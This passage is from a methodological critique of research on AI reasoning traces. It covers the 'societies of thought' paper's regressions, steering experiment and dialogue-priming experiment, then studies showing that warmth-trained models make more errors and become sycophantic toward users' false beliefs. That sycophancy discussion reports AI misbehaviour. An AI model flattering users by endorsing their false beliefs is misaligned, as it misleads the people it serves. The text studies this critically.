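behaviour_im is 1 if model m's trace on problem i shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b_m is model m's difference from its reference model, which is DeepSeek-V3 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-2.5-32B for QwQ. The other terms have the same meaning as before.

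| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +34.5 points | +45.9 points |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Seven of the eight differences are large, and with 49,572 traces they are very unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's traces, for example, were 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain repeated question-answering.

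The exception matters because conflict is the behaviour most like a debate. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.19 conflicts per trace and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.50, but the difference nearly disappears when the regression adjusts for length and treats conflict as present or absent instead of counting it. For this pair, the regression therefore provides no good evidence of more internal disagreement than longer text would produce anyway.

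Adjusting for length is also difficult here. DeepSeek-R1 made about 58 statements per trace that the judge counted as giving information, opinions or suggestions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek-V3, so presumably few of DeepSeek-V3's traces were as long as a typical one from DeepSeek-R1. With so little overlap, the estimate depends on the assumption that a behaviour's frequency rises linearly with the logarithm of length. If it doesn't, some of the effect of length will appear as a difference between models.

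More importantly, this regression predicts behaviour from the model and does not include accuracy. It shows that reasoning models have more conversational behaviour, but it does not test whether that behaviour makes them more accurate.

It is also hard to tell from the data whether dialogue-like reasoning helps. Each model answered each problem only once, so there are no repeated DeepSeek-R1 traces for the same problem to compare.

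Conversation was also more common on hard problems. Traces averaged 6.0 conflicts on the main set of GPQA science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. The paper suggests that models use conversation when a problem requires it. Pooling all of one model's traces would therefore probably make conflict look harmful, as pooling did for expressed doubt.

### The mediation analysis

The claim about accuracy comes from a mediation analysis, which splits the advantage of reasoning models into parts that supposedly pass through different behaviours. It excludes the instruction-following problems, whose answers are hard to grade, and uses the other 7,738. Leaving out the problem effects, its two main equations are

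S_k = a_k·R + error

correct = d·R + Σ b_k·S_k + Σ c_j·C_j + g·log(length) + error

R is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for an ordinary one. S_k is the count of one of eight social behaviours (the four conversational ones and the four groups of roles), and C_j is the count of verification, backtracking, subgoal setting or working backwards. The coefficient a_k is how many more instances of a social behaviour a reasoning model produces, and b_k is how much accuracy changes with each instance when everything else in the equation stays the same. The product a_k·b_k is the part of the accuracy advantage that passes through that behaviour. The direct effect, d, is the part that the counted behaviours don't explain.

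A third equation lets social behaviours affect the C_j, so that a conflict can, for example, lead to a check that improves the answer. This indirect route adds only about one percentage point. The effect through the C_j alone is close to zero.

Kim and colleagues report a total of about 7 points for the eight social behaviours. Multiplying their coefficients shows where it comes from:

| Social behaviour | Extra instances per trace | Accuracy per instance | Product |
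|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 4.0 | +0.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Perspective shift | 3.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Reconciliation | 1.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Positive roles | 4.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |
| Negative roles | 9.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Asking | 3.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Giving | 46.8 | 0.0 | between 0 and −2.3 |

The four conversational behaviours' associations with accuracy almost cancel out. Perspective shifts and conflicts are both associated with lower accuracy, to a statistically significant degree. Nearly all of the 7 points comes from positive roles, which in these traces mostly means agreeing, so the result is weak evidence that debate among perspectives makes models more accurate.

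The mediation analysis may also have cause and effect reversed. A model that has just found a working solution is likely to write something approving. In one of the paper's Countdown traces, the model writes "Yes, that's it!" and "Perfect!" after finding the right equation, so the approval can't have helped it find the equation. Mediation analysis assumes that the behaviour comes before the success, and counts taken over a whole trace can't show whether it did.

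The regression also assumes that nothing else affects both the behaviours and accuracy, but the choice of model affects both. The equation has one indicator for reasoning models but no separate baseline for each of the six models, so differences between an ordinary model with 671 billion parameters and one with 8 billion can influence b_k. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four ordinary models, also expresses agreement most often. If it is the most accurate of them, agreement will look useful even if it has no effect on accuracy.

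The analysis does not adjust the extra counts for trace length. The coefficient for perspective shifts, 3.27, is the average for the two reasoning models (4.44) minus the average for the four ordinary ones (1.17). Part of what the analysis attributes to social behaviour is therefore a consequence of length. The accuracy equation does adjust for length, and in it, tripling a trace's length goes with accuracy about 15 points lower. The analysis therefore divides up the accuracy advantage that reasoning models would have if they wrote no more than ordinary models, rather than the advantage observed on a benchmark.

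### Over 20% or over 60%?

Two different percentages have been published for the share of the accuracy advantage that social behaviours explain. The version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* submitted on 15 January 2026 gives more than 20% in the caption to its mediation figure. Its abstract states that the behaviours account for the advantage but gives no percentage, and the ICML abstract uses the same wording. "Over 60%" comes from an undated abstract on Google's research site, which has the same title but lists only three authors, Kim, Evans and Lai (2026).

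The Google abstract appears to be from an earlier draft. It mentions DeepSeek-R1 but not QwQ, and it compares training on dialogues with training on answers alone, whereas the January paper compares dialogues with monologues.

To get the percentage, the authors divide the paths that involve social behaviours by the sum of all the paths:

share = (social + social via cognitive) / (direct + social + cognitive + social via cognitive)

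The January version's table of coefficients lists a direct effect of 0.253. With the other paths included, the share is (0.07 + 0.01) / (0.253 + 0.07 + 0.00 + 0.01), or about 24%, which agrees with "more than 20%". But the supplement's text gives a direct effect of 0.06. The share would then be 0.08 / 0.14, or 57%, and because the published figures are rounded, the exact share could be slightly above 60%. The text also gives a total effect of 0.26, which matches neither sum.

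The 0.06 is probably left over from the earlier draft. The supplement's equations still include DeepSeek-R1 as the only reasoning model, and they add up 12 social behaviours, while the text lists eight. If so, the estimated contribution of social behaviour hardly changed between versions, and its share fell because the unexplained part of the advantage became about four times as large. Neither version explains this increase, which may have happened when the authors added QwQ or changed the set of behaviours.

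The January coefficients support 24%, so "over 60%" shouldn't be quoted as the paper's result. The 24% is a share of a correlation, calculated under the assumptions above. It does not mean that reasoning models would lose that share of their advantage if they stopped conversing.

### Steering a model towards "Oh!"

The steering experiment is better evidence because it involved changing something inside a model and measuring the result. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A sparse autoencoder had decomposed the activity of one of its layers into 32,768 features, each responding to a particular kind of text.

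Kim and colleagues looked for features that were active mostly in conversations and near the start of sentences. From the candidates they picked number 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!" and which a language model summarised as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational. At every token, they added a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the layer's activations, h:

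h′ = h + s·d

A positive steering strength pushes the model towards the feature and a negative one pushes it away. On 1,024 Countdown problems, accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at a strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10.

Problem difficulty can't explain the rise in accuracy, since the problems were the same at every steering strength. Early success can't explain it either, because the steering came first. So changing this feature did raise accuracy, but it's still unclear whether it did so by making the model's reasoning more like a dialogue.

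The behaviours changed as follows, in instances per trace. The first four rows are adjusted for length.

| | Strength −10 | Strength +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | −0.83 | +2.20 |
| Perspective shifts | −0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflicts of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliations | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verifications | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracks | −1.14 | +0.88 |
| **Accuracy** | **−3.3 points** | **+27.7 points** |

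Negative steering removed more conflict and backtracking than positive steering added, and nearly as many perspective shifts. Yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, which could be chance. If these behaviours produced the 27.7-point gain from positive steering, removing a similar amount should have lowered accuracy more. The unsteered model may solve only easy puzzles that need no internal debate, in which case removing these behaviours would have little effect. Verification and question-answering are better candidates for explaining the gain, since positive steering increased both much more than negative steering reduced them.

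The paper includes a second mediation analysis of the steering results. Verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and working backwards accounted for 0.066 of the gain and left a direct effect of 0.228. The paper interprets the direct effect as conversational features helping the model explore possible solutions. But the conversational behaviours weren't among the mediators, so the direct effect includes everything else that steering changed, conversational or not.

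### Random features as a control

Almost any disturbance might improve a model's accuracy, so a further experiment steered 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. Steering the conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than steering the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Feature 30939 raised accuracy much more than the average feature in either group.

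This is a good control, and it makes a general benefit from disturbance unlikely. However, the random conversational features also had to be active near the start of sentences, while the non-conversational ones did not. Words that open a sentence, such as "so" or "first", often determine what kind of reasoning step follows. The 4.2 points could therefore reflect control over how sentences begin. The non-conversational features should have met the same condition, to separate this from any effect of conversational style.

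The small average benefit also suggests that most of feature 30939's 27.7-point gain comes from something more specific than being conversational. With only 16 problems per feature, the margin of error for any one random feature is more than 20 points, so the experiment can't show how unusual feature 30939 is.

The authors also tried strengths of −15 and +15 but dropped both because accuracy was lower, which they attribute to excessive steering. This is plausible, since pushing activations too far often degrades a model's text. The omission doesn't affect the comparison between 0 and +10, but accuracy rises with steering only up to a point, and the authors chose the range after seeing the results.

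### Longer traces, or a different style?

Steering towards surprise seems to make traces much longer. In the paper's example, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered trace is a single paragraph, while in the steered one the model tries so many combinations that the paper omits the middle. A longer search helps in Countdown because each extra attempt is another chance to find the solution.

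Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared conversational behaviours and the variety of active features, but they describe no such adjustment when comparing accuracy between the chosen and random features, where they control only for the problem. This is correct for estimating the total effect of steering, because length is a mediator. But they also claim that the benefit comes from more than extended computation, and the 27.7-point gain in accuracy can't support that claim without a comparison at equal length. The S1 method could provide one by extending unsteered traces to the length of the steered ones.

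The example also suggests that steering may have returned the model to its usual style. The steered trace begins "Okay, so I have this problem", goes through many attempts and checks its answer at the end, as is usual for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The unsteered trace is unusually short and polished for such a model, and it divides by 2.5 and multiplies by 1.5, although neither number is available.

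So steering may return the model to its normal way of reasoning, after the prompt had pushed it into a shorter style. This inference rests on one published example, which was probably chosen for its clear contrast, but it would fit the numbers. Suppose the model solves 55% of puzzles in its long style and 10% in its short one. If it uses the long style 38% of the time, its accuracy is 27%, and steering it to use the long style every time raises accuracy to 55%. Conversation could be part of how the long style sounds without helping the model solve puzzles. Liu and colleagues found that a prompt template can hide much of a base model's ability, and the prompt could have the same effect here.

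Researchers could easily test this by counting how many unsteered traces use the long style and comparing their accuracy with that of steered traces. They could also repeat the experiment with the developers' recommended prompt format. If unsteered accuracy then rose to about 55% and steering added nothing, most of the reported gain would have come from offsetting a bad prompt.

Grading is a smaller concern. The study used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to check whether each final answer matched the target. A short program could have avoided grading errors by checking the arithmetic and confirming that the equation used only the given numbers, but such errors are unlikely to account for a doubling of accuracy.

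### Are there several voices?

The evidence for distinct perspectives comes from the judge, which split each trace into voices, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one and described its expertise. DeepSeek-R1's voices differed from one another more than DeepSeek-V3's did in agreeableness and neuroticism, but less in conscientiousness. The judge found five voices in one chemistry trace, including a sceptical verifier and an expert in recalling similar reactions.

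The judge was tested on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speaker labels removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers, and it assigned 82% of the text to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge can evidently tell speakers apart when a text has several. But every debate had at least two, so the test can't show how often the judge finds several speakers in the work of one person. Transcripts of people thinking aloud alone would be a better check. The risk of this error is considerable, because the judge's instructions list "wait", "but" and "let me check" as possible signs of a new perspective, so it can mistake a model checking its own calculation for a second speaker.

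The study also looked for evidence of distinct voices in the model's internal activations. With length held constant, traces after positive steering activated about 316 more features related to personality and 391 more related to expertise. These labels rely on automatic descriptions of the features, and some are doubtful. Feature 26139 appears in the personality list as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and in the expertise list as a feature for integers and their properties, with identical activation figures in both. On a number puzzle, the second description is more believable. Nearly half of all the features are classed as expertise, and many of those that increased most concern arithmetic, as one would expect from a model that tries more calculations.

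Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Less social explanations are also possible. The model may have learned that certain phrases tend to precede useful steps, or it may be weighing several hypotheses that look like a conversation when written out in sequence. Counts of questions and objections in the text would look the same in each case.

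## Training on dialogues or monologues: persona text, answer tags and shared puzzles

Kim and colleagues also trained small models on written dialogues. This has an advantage over searching finished traces for signs of conversation, because the researchers choose the training text. If discussion among characters helps a model reason, training on dialogues should help it more than training on monologues about the same problems.

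In the first experiment, which used no examples, reinforcement learning on Countdown raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Question-answering and conflicts of perspective became more common during training, although the reward did not depend on them. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation barely changed. The paper takes this as a sign that conversation helped the model, but it is weak evidence that accuracy and some conversational behaviours rose together during training.

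The published example, a trace from step 120, also fails to solve its puzzle, which is to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The judge found two voices working together in it. After eight attempts, the trace ends with the suggestion that the puzzle may be impossible, but one solution is 44 − 3 × (66 − 56).

### Three starting points

The priming experiment is a stronger test. Before reinforcement learning, one copy of the small model trained on 500 dialogues, another trained on 500 monologues, and a third had no priming. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote 3,600 dialogues about Countdown puzzles, with two, three or four speakers. The researchers sampled 600 that reached a correct solution, and the larger model then wrote a correct monologue for each of those 600 puzzles. The researchers used 500 examples from each set for training and the other 100 for validation. Each primed copy went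 through its examples five times in batches of 64, or about 40 updates.

All three copies then had the same reinforcement learning, with this reward for each attempt:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the output has its reasoning between "think" tags and a single equation between "answer" tags, and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,024 puzzles held out of training. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B.

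| Model | Step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the gap closes. The main text reports higher final accuracy after dialogues, but the caption to the training curves says both versions eventually converge. Qwen's two curves do end up close together, but Llama's don't. The unprimed Qwen model also catches up with the dialogue-primed one, so for Qwen, dialogues seem to have sped up learning without raising final accuracy. The lead was also short. Accuracy rose from about zero to 38% in 40 steps, or about a point per step, so a 10-point lead amounts to roughly 10 of the 250 steps.

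With 1,024 test puzzles, the margin of error on that lead is about 4 points, so chance in the choice of puzzles doesn't explain it. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. In a side comparison of two reinforcement-learning methods, the unprimed Qwen model finished its 250 steps with an average reward of 0.5665. If nearly all its answers had the right layout, its accuracy was about 52%, since 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 is about 0.57. Elsewhere, the paper gives 58% for the same model, method and number of steps. The difference may come from using different puzzles, but it may also come from variation between repeats of the same training. Such variation is much less likely to explain Llama's 22-point gap.

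### One puzzle written two ways

The dialogue and monologue sets cover the same puzzles, every example reaches a correct answer, and one model wrote both sets. So the dialogues' advantage can't come from easier puzzles, a better teacher model or more correct solutions.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the two formats with a puzzle whose goal is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. In the monologue, a single voice works out (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 in three steps and checks the result. The dialogue first describes two characters, an extrovert mathematician who likes arithmetic shortcuts and an analytical engineer who values efficiency. The mathematician calculates 30 − 25 = 5. The engineer proposes multiplying by 4, the mathematician objects that this gives 20 instead of 32, and the engineer starts to recalculate. The group then settles on the same solution as the monologue.

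The supplement has three longer pairs of examples and the full prompts that produced the data. They show how much else changes along with the number of speakers.

| | Dialogues | Monologues | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona descriptions | 60 to 100 words in the longer examples | None | Dialogues |
| Speakers | Two to four, each with a number | One | Dialogues, if the theory is right |
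| Advice to the model writing the examples | Disagreement can help; don't be too polite | Reason step by step | Dialogues |
| Length | Longer in every published pair | Shorter | Unclear |
| Closing tags | A group solution | The answer tags that later earn a reward | Monologues |

### Answer tags and the reward

The tags are the easiest difference to assess. The monologues already have the layout that earns the format reward, but the dialogues put each turn in a numbered tag and end with a group-consensus tag in the short example and a group-solution tag in the longer ones. This was deliberate, since the prompt for the dialogues requires the group-solution tags and forbids any text outside the prescribed tags.

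A model that keeps writing this way during reinforcement learning gets no format reward. If the grading program looks for a solution only between the answer tags, as such programs commonly do, a correct equation inside group-solution tags earns 0 instead of 0.9. The prompt asks for the answer tags, so the model can learn to use them, but it is at a disadvantage until it does. Qwen still did better after training on dialogues, so the tags can't explain its lead and may have reduced it.

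The reward may also have discouraged dialogue, because it favours a single reasoning block and a model that writes numbered speakers could score higher by dropping them. The behaviour counts that Kim and colleagues publish for the training period come from the unprimed model, so they don't show whether the dialogue-primed model was still writing dialogues at step 40, when it was ahead. If it had already gone back to a single voice, it must have kept something else from the examples, such as a tendency to try another combination.

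### Persona text is also advice

Persona descriptions could help because of the ordinary problem-solving instructions they contain rather than the characters they describe. In the longer examples, one thinker likes to "double-check every step", another considers all possible cases before concluding, and a third is not afraid to challenge assumptions.

Some descriptions also reveal the type of problem. The example about greatest common divisors describes a mathematician with a background in number theory, and the one about assigning outfits to fashion models describes an expert in combinatorics. Priming trained the model to write the whole example, including the descriptions, when given only the problem. A dialogue-primed model would therefore begin by naming a suitable field and writing some good advice, which could improve its answer even if only one character then spoke.

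In the Qwen experiment, every dialogue had both persona text and several speakers, and no monologue had either. The results therefore cannot show how much each contributed to the 10-point lead.

In the Llama experiment, unlike the Qwen one, the researchers merged the reasoning of all the speakers into one block, to make the dialogues and monologues more similar in length. This removed the numbered turns and may have removed the persona descriptions too, since the paper mentions only reasoning content going into the block. If so, neither persona text nor speaker labels can explain Llama's 22-point gap, which is the larger of the two. The remaining text would be a single stream of proposals, objections and replies, much like the trace of an ordinary reasoning model. The gap would then be decent evidence that dialogue-like content matters, but not that a cast of characters does. The Llama experiment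 also isn't a straightforward repeat of the Qwen one, because both the model and the examples changed.

Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) also combined characters with turn-taking in *DialogueReason*, which used reinforcement learning to train two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models to reason through dialogues between agents. They tested the models on prompts that each contained several unrelated questions. Such prompts are difficult for a model that reasons in a single voice. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME problems, for example, fell from 74.4% with one question per prompt to 26.7% with ten. The dialogue-trained models did better than single-voice models on the more complex combinations. But this may be because a new speaker or scene for each question keeps the questions apart, and numbered headings might do that just as well.

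### Mistakes and corrections

The monologue about reaching 32 goes directly to the solution, while the dialogue includes a failed attempt. That difference may matter more than who is speaking. Gandhi and colleagues had already found that example traces with backtracking greatly improve Llama's results on Countdown, and those traces had no characters. A monologue can also try 5 × 4, get 20, and go back to add the 3 first.

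The two prompts probably made failed attempts more common in the dialogues, because only the dialogue prompt mentions disagreement, but it is less clear how much more common. In the longer example about divisors, one speaker wrongly rules out the pair 2 and 7, and the other catches the mistake. The corresponding monologue handles both pairs correctly from the start. In the other two longer examples, about the outfits and about people swapping coloured balls, the speakers never disagree and just take turns at the steps of an ordinary solution.

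Kim and colleagues already had a judge that counts conflicts, checks and backtracks. Running it on both sets of 500 examples would show how much the sets differ in these behaviours. If the dialogues contain several times more corrections than the monologues, the experiment is largely another test of backtracking. If the counts are similar, backtracking is a poor explanation for the difference in results, and persona text and turn-taking become more plausible.

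If dialogues teach a model to make more attempts, the resulting extra length is a mediator, not a confound. Persona descriptions, however, add words without adding attempts. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning, so a dialogue-primed model that spends 100 or more of them introducing its characters has less room to search.

### Practice on the same puzzles

According to the paper's methods section, the priming, reward and test all used Countdown. This affects the comparison with the unprimed model, which had seen no worked solutions when reinforcement learning began. Any 500 correct solutions might have given it a similar head start. The comparison between dialogues and monologues isn't biased by the shared task, because both primed models had the same practice.

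The published abstracts don't all use the same comparison. The one inside the January paper mentions both unprimed and monologue-primed models. The abstract Kim and colleagues posted alongside that paper and their ICML abstract both claim faster improvement only "over base models". Readers of these two abstracts therefore see the comparison that mixes the effects of practice and dialogue, not the better-controlled comparison with monologue-primed models.

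It is also not entirely clear what the models practised. The paper presents the three longer pairs of examples as fine-tuning data, but they are about divisors, outfits and coloured balls, and none is a Countdown puzzle. They may come from another version of the data. If the real priming sets contained many non-Countdown problems, practice on Countdown would be a weaker explanation for the head start over the unprimed model, though general practice in solving problems and laying out answers would still be a good one.

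### From number puzzles to political headlines

A test on an unrelated task can rule out practice on the same puzzles as the cause of a gain. Kim and colleagues primed Qwen and Llama with Countdown dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to train them to judge political claims. The 23,299 claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, whose six ratings they reduced to three: true, half true and false. Early in training, the dialogue-primed models improved faster than unprimed ones.

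Skill at combining numbers doesn't help a model decide whether a politician's statement is true, so the priming must have taught something more general. But the experiment had no monologue-primed model, so that lesson may not be specific to dialogue. It could be to write out reasoning before answering, or to put the answer where the prompt asks for it. An unprimed base model has to learn these habits from the reward, which would slow it most early in training, when the difference appeared.

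The dialogues also came from GPT-4.1, whereas the examples for the main experiment came from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Part of the benefit could therefore come from imitating a more capable model, whatever the format. The result is evidence that priming on one task can speed up learning on another, but not that dialogues do this better than monologues. Testing that would require a group primed with monologues written by GPT-4.1.

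### Do dialogues with wrong answers help?

In the undated abstract on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues make the bolder claim that dialogues speed up learning compared with training on answers alone, "even when dialogues lead to incorrect solutions". The January paper contains no such result, and all 600 of its dialogues reach correct solutions.

The claim probably comes from an experiment in the earlier draft. The January supplement still calls the dialogue group "Conversation → Correct" in its account of the political test, which makes most sense if there was once an incorrect group too. The discussion section also concludes that the benefit comes from conversational structure, not correctness. But both sets of examples were entirely correct, so correctness can't explain the difference between them, and the experiment can't show whether dialogues would work without it.

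The claim is still plausible, because Gandhi and colleagues' priming worked equally well with wrong solutions. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, models primed with incorrect traces improved or declined on nearly the same tasks as models primed with correct ones. But when each question was paired with the trace for a different question, models earned almost no reward on Countdown and stopped improving after 60 to 80 updates. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in that deleting, inserting or shuffling the steps of example traces did far more harm than changing the content within steps. A dialogue that ends in a wrong answer can still be about the right puzzle and follow a sensible order.

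None of these results depends on dialogue. If monologues with wrong answers work too, the finding in the Google abstract is weak evidence about the effect of conversation. The comparison with answer-only training is also weak evidence, because a bare answer lacks worked steps as well as speakers.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) adds another possible explanation for differences between priming sets. On Countdown and three other benchmarks, it found that training on traces written by a model could improve reasoning even when all their final answers were wrong, and often worked better than training on correct traces written by people. It attributed this partly to usable steps in the wrong traces and partly to the text being closer to what the student model would write itself, which makes it easier to learn from. Rewording the human traces to sound more like the model also improved results.

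Dialogues and monologues might differ in how familiar they are to the student. Descriptions of invented thinkers seem less familiar to a base model than plain working, which would favour the monologues. Researchers could easily measure this difference by calculating the average probability that Qwen and Llama assign to each token in the two sets before any priming.

### Separating the factors

A crossed design varies persona text and the number of speakers independently. It needs four sets of examples: one speaker or several, each with and without persona text.

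The existing dialogues could supply all four sets. For the monologues, an editor or a language model would remove the speaker labels and turn replies into self-corrections, so that "You're right, I overlooked that" becomes "No, I overlooked something," but keep every calculation, mistake and correction. The persona description for a monologue would combine the original speakers' traits. In the sets without persona text, a neutral passage of the same length, such as a restatement of the rules, would replace it. All four sets would use the think and answer tags that the reward requires.

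A fifth set would contain direct monologues without mistakes, lengthened with restatements to match the other sets in length. All four crossed sets contain the same mistakes and corrections, so comparing them with one another can't show whether the mistakes and corrections matter.

The persona effect is the average gain from adding persona text, taken over the one-voice and several-voice sets. The speaker effect is the average gain from using several voices instead of one, taken over the sets with and without persona text. These two effects always add up to the difference between the extremes:

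full dialogue − plain single voice = persona effect + speaker effect

The published experiment compares only the two extremes and does not control for corrections, length or tags. Even if those made no difference, Qwen's 10-point lead could come entirely from personas or entirely from turn-taking. It could also combine a 15-point gain from turn-taking with a 5-point loss from personas. The crossed design would distinguish these cases. The table shows Qwen's predicted accuracy at step 40 under each explanation, using the published 28% and 38% as the low and high values.

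| Source of the gain | One voice | One voice, persona text | Several voices | Several voices, persona text | Long direct monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona text | 28% | 38% | 28% | 38% | 28% |
| Turn-taking | 28% | 28% | 38% | 38% | 28% |
| Distinct characters in discussion | 28% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 28% |
| Mistakes and corrections | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 28% |
| Length | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

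The explanation closest to the idea of a society of thought is that the gain comes from distinct characters in discussion. It predicts an interaction in which persona text helps only when there are several speakers to disagree with one another. Real results would probably combine several effects, such as a large gain from corrections and a small additional gain from turn-taking.

The researchers should then repeat the comparison on an unrelated task, such as the political claims, with the same model writing all the examples and an unprimed group for reference. If dialogue teaches a general way of reasoning, the groups primed on several voices should lead on that task too. If priming mainly teaches the model to lay out its reasoning and answer properly, all five primed groups should start faster than the unprimed one and differ little from one another. If the benefit came from practice at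 Countdown, the primed groups should have no advantage.

Each set also needs several training runs. If repeat runs of the same training have a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per set would give the persona and speaker effects a standard error of about 2.2 points each, small enough to detect a 10-point effect easily. The standard error of the interaction would be about 4.5 points, because it is a difference between two differences. Measuring it as precisely as the other two effects would take four times as many runs.

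## Warm and expert personas: does the character change the accuracy?

Persona descriptions in example traces can give a model a character, but more often a developer trains the model to write in a certain voice, or a user adds a line such as "You are an expert in biology" to the prompt. If accuracy then changes, something other than the character may be the cause. A model playing a warm friend changes its tone, but it may also write shorter replies and be more willing to guess. The line about biology also hints at the subject of the question, as did some of the persona text in Kim and colleagues' dialogues.

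Topic cues can change accuracy even when the model plays no character. *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the person asking the question. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, off-topic descriptions reduced models' accuracy by up to 55% of its original level, while on-topic ones raised accuracy for almost all models.

### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to sound warmer. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies in two passes. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

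The models gave free-text answers to 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 questions that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for model and task. The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tasks, so 7.43 is a better summary of the effect on ordinary questions.

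The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. This gap is the evidence for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's belief whether or not it is right. But about two-thirds of the gap was already there when the user expressed no belief, so sycophancy can't account for all of it.

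Some of the widening may also come from measuring the gap in percentage points. The regression works with odds, and warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5. That raises an error rate from 20% to 28%, or from 40% to just over 50%. False beliefs made the original models less accurate too, so the gap in points would have grown even if warmth training had the same effect on the odds throughout. The gap also varied with how the user sounded. With no false belief, it was 11.9 points for users who sounded sad and 5.2 for those who sounded deferential.

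### What the controls exclude

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The warm models scored about the same as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. For the other four models, a broad loss of knowledge or mathematical ability is therefore an unlikely explanation. Weakened safety training is also unlikely, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

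Reply length explains very little of the effect of warmth on errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and each extra 100 characters went with 0.32 points fewer errors. Adjusting for length lowers the estimated effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Length could be a mediator if warm models leave out useful facts, but even then it would account for only a small part of the effect.

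For the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. This rules out the choice of conversations and fine-tuning itself as the cause of the warm versions' errors in these three models. A neutral rewrite would isolate warmth better, because directness may itself improve answers. The researchers also trained GPT-4o's cold version at a lower learning-rate setting, 0.1 instead of 0.25, because cold training was unstable at the higher one.

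In the last control, the same three models received the warmth instructions in a prompt, with no training. Accuracy often fell, by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after training. The trade-off can therefore occur without training damage. However, there was no neutral prompt of the same length, so some of the drop might have come from adding instructions of any kind.

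One of the two remaining explanations is that warm models may decline to answer less often. Except on the conspiracy questions, the analysis left out replies in which a model declined to answer. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. The original version declines 15 of the other 30 and gets 15 wrong, an error rate of 15 out of 85, or 18%. If the warm version declines only 5, it gets 25 out of 95 wrong, or 26%. The error rate rises by almost 9 percentage points even though both versions answer the same 70 questions correctly. Counting "declined" as a separate outcome would settle whether this happened. The test with harmful requests doesn't, because refusing to help with a crime is different from declining a question the model can't answer.

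Another possible confound is the content of the rewritten replies used to train the models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions. They require GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. If some rewrites softened a correction, the models learned to soften corrections. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare one.

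### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the conversations themselves do most of the damage. They rebuilt the training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Averaging their results over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA gives these changes in accuracy:

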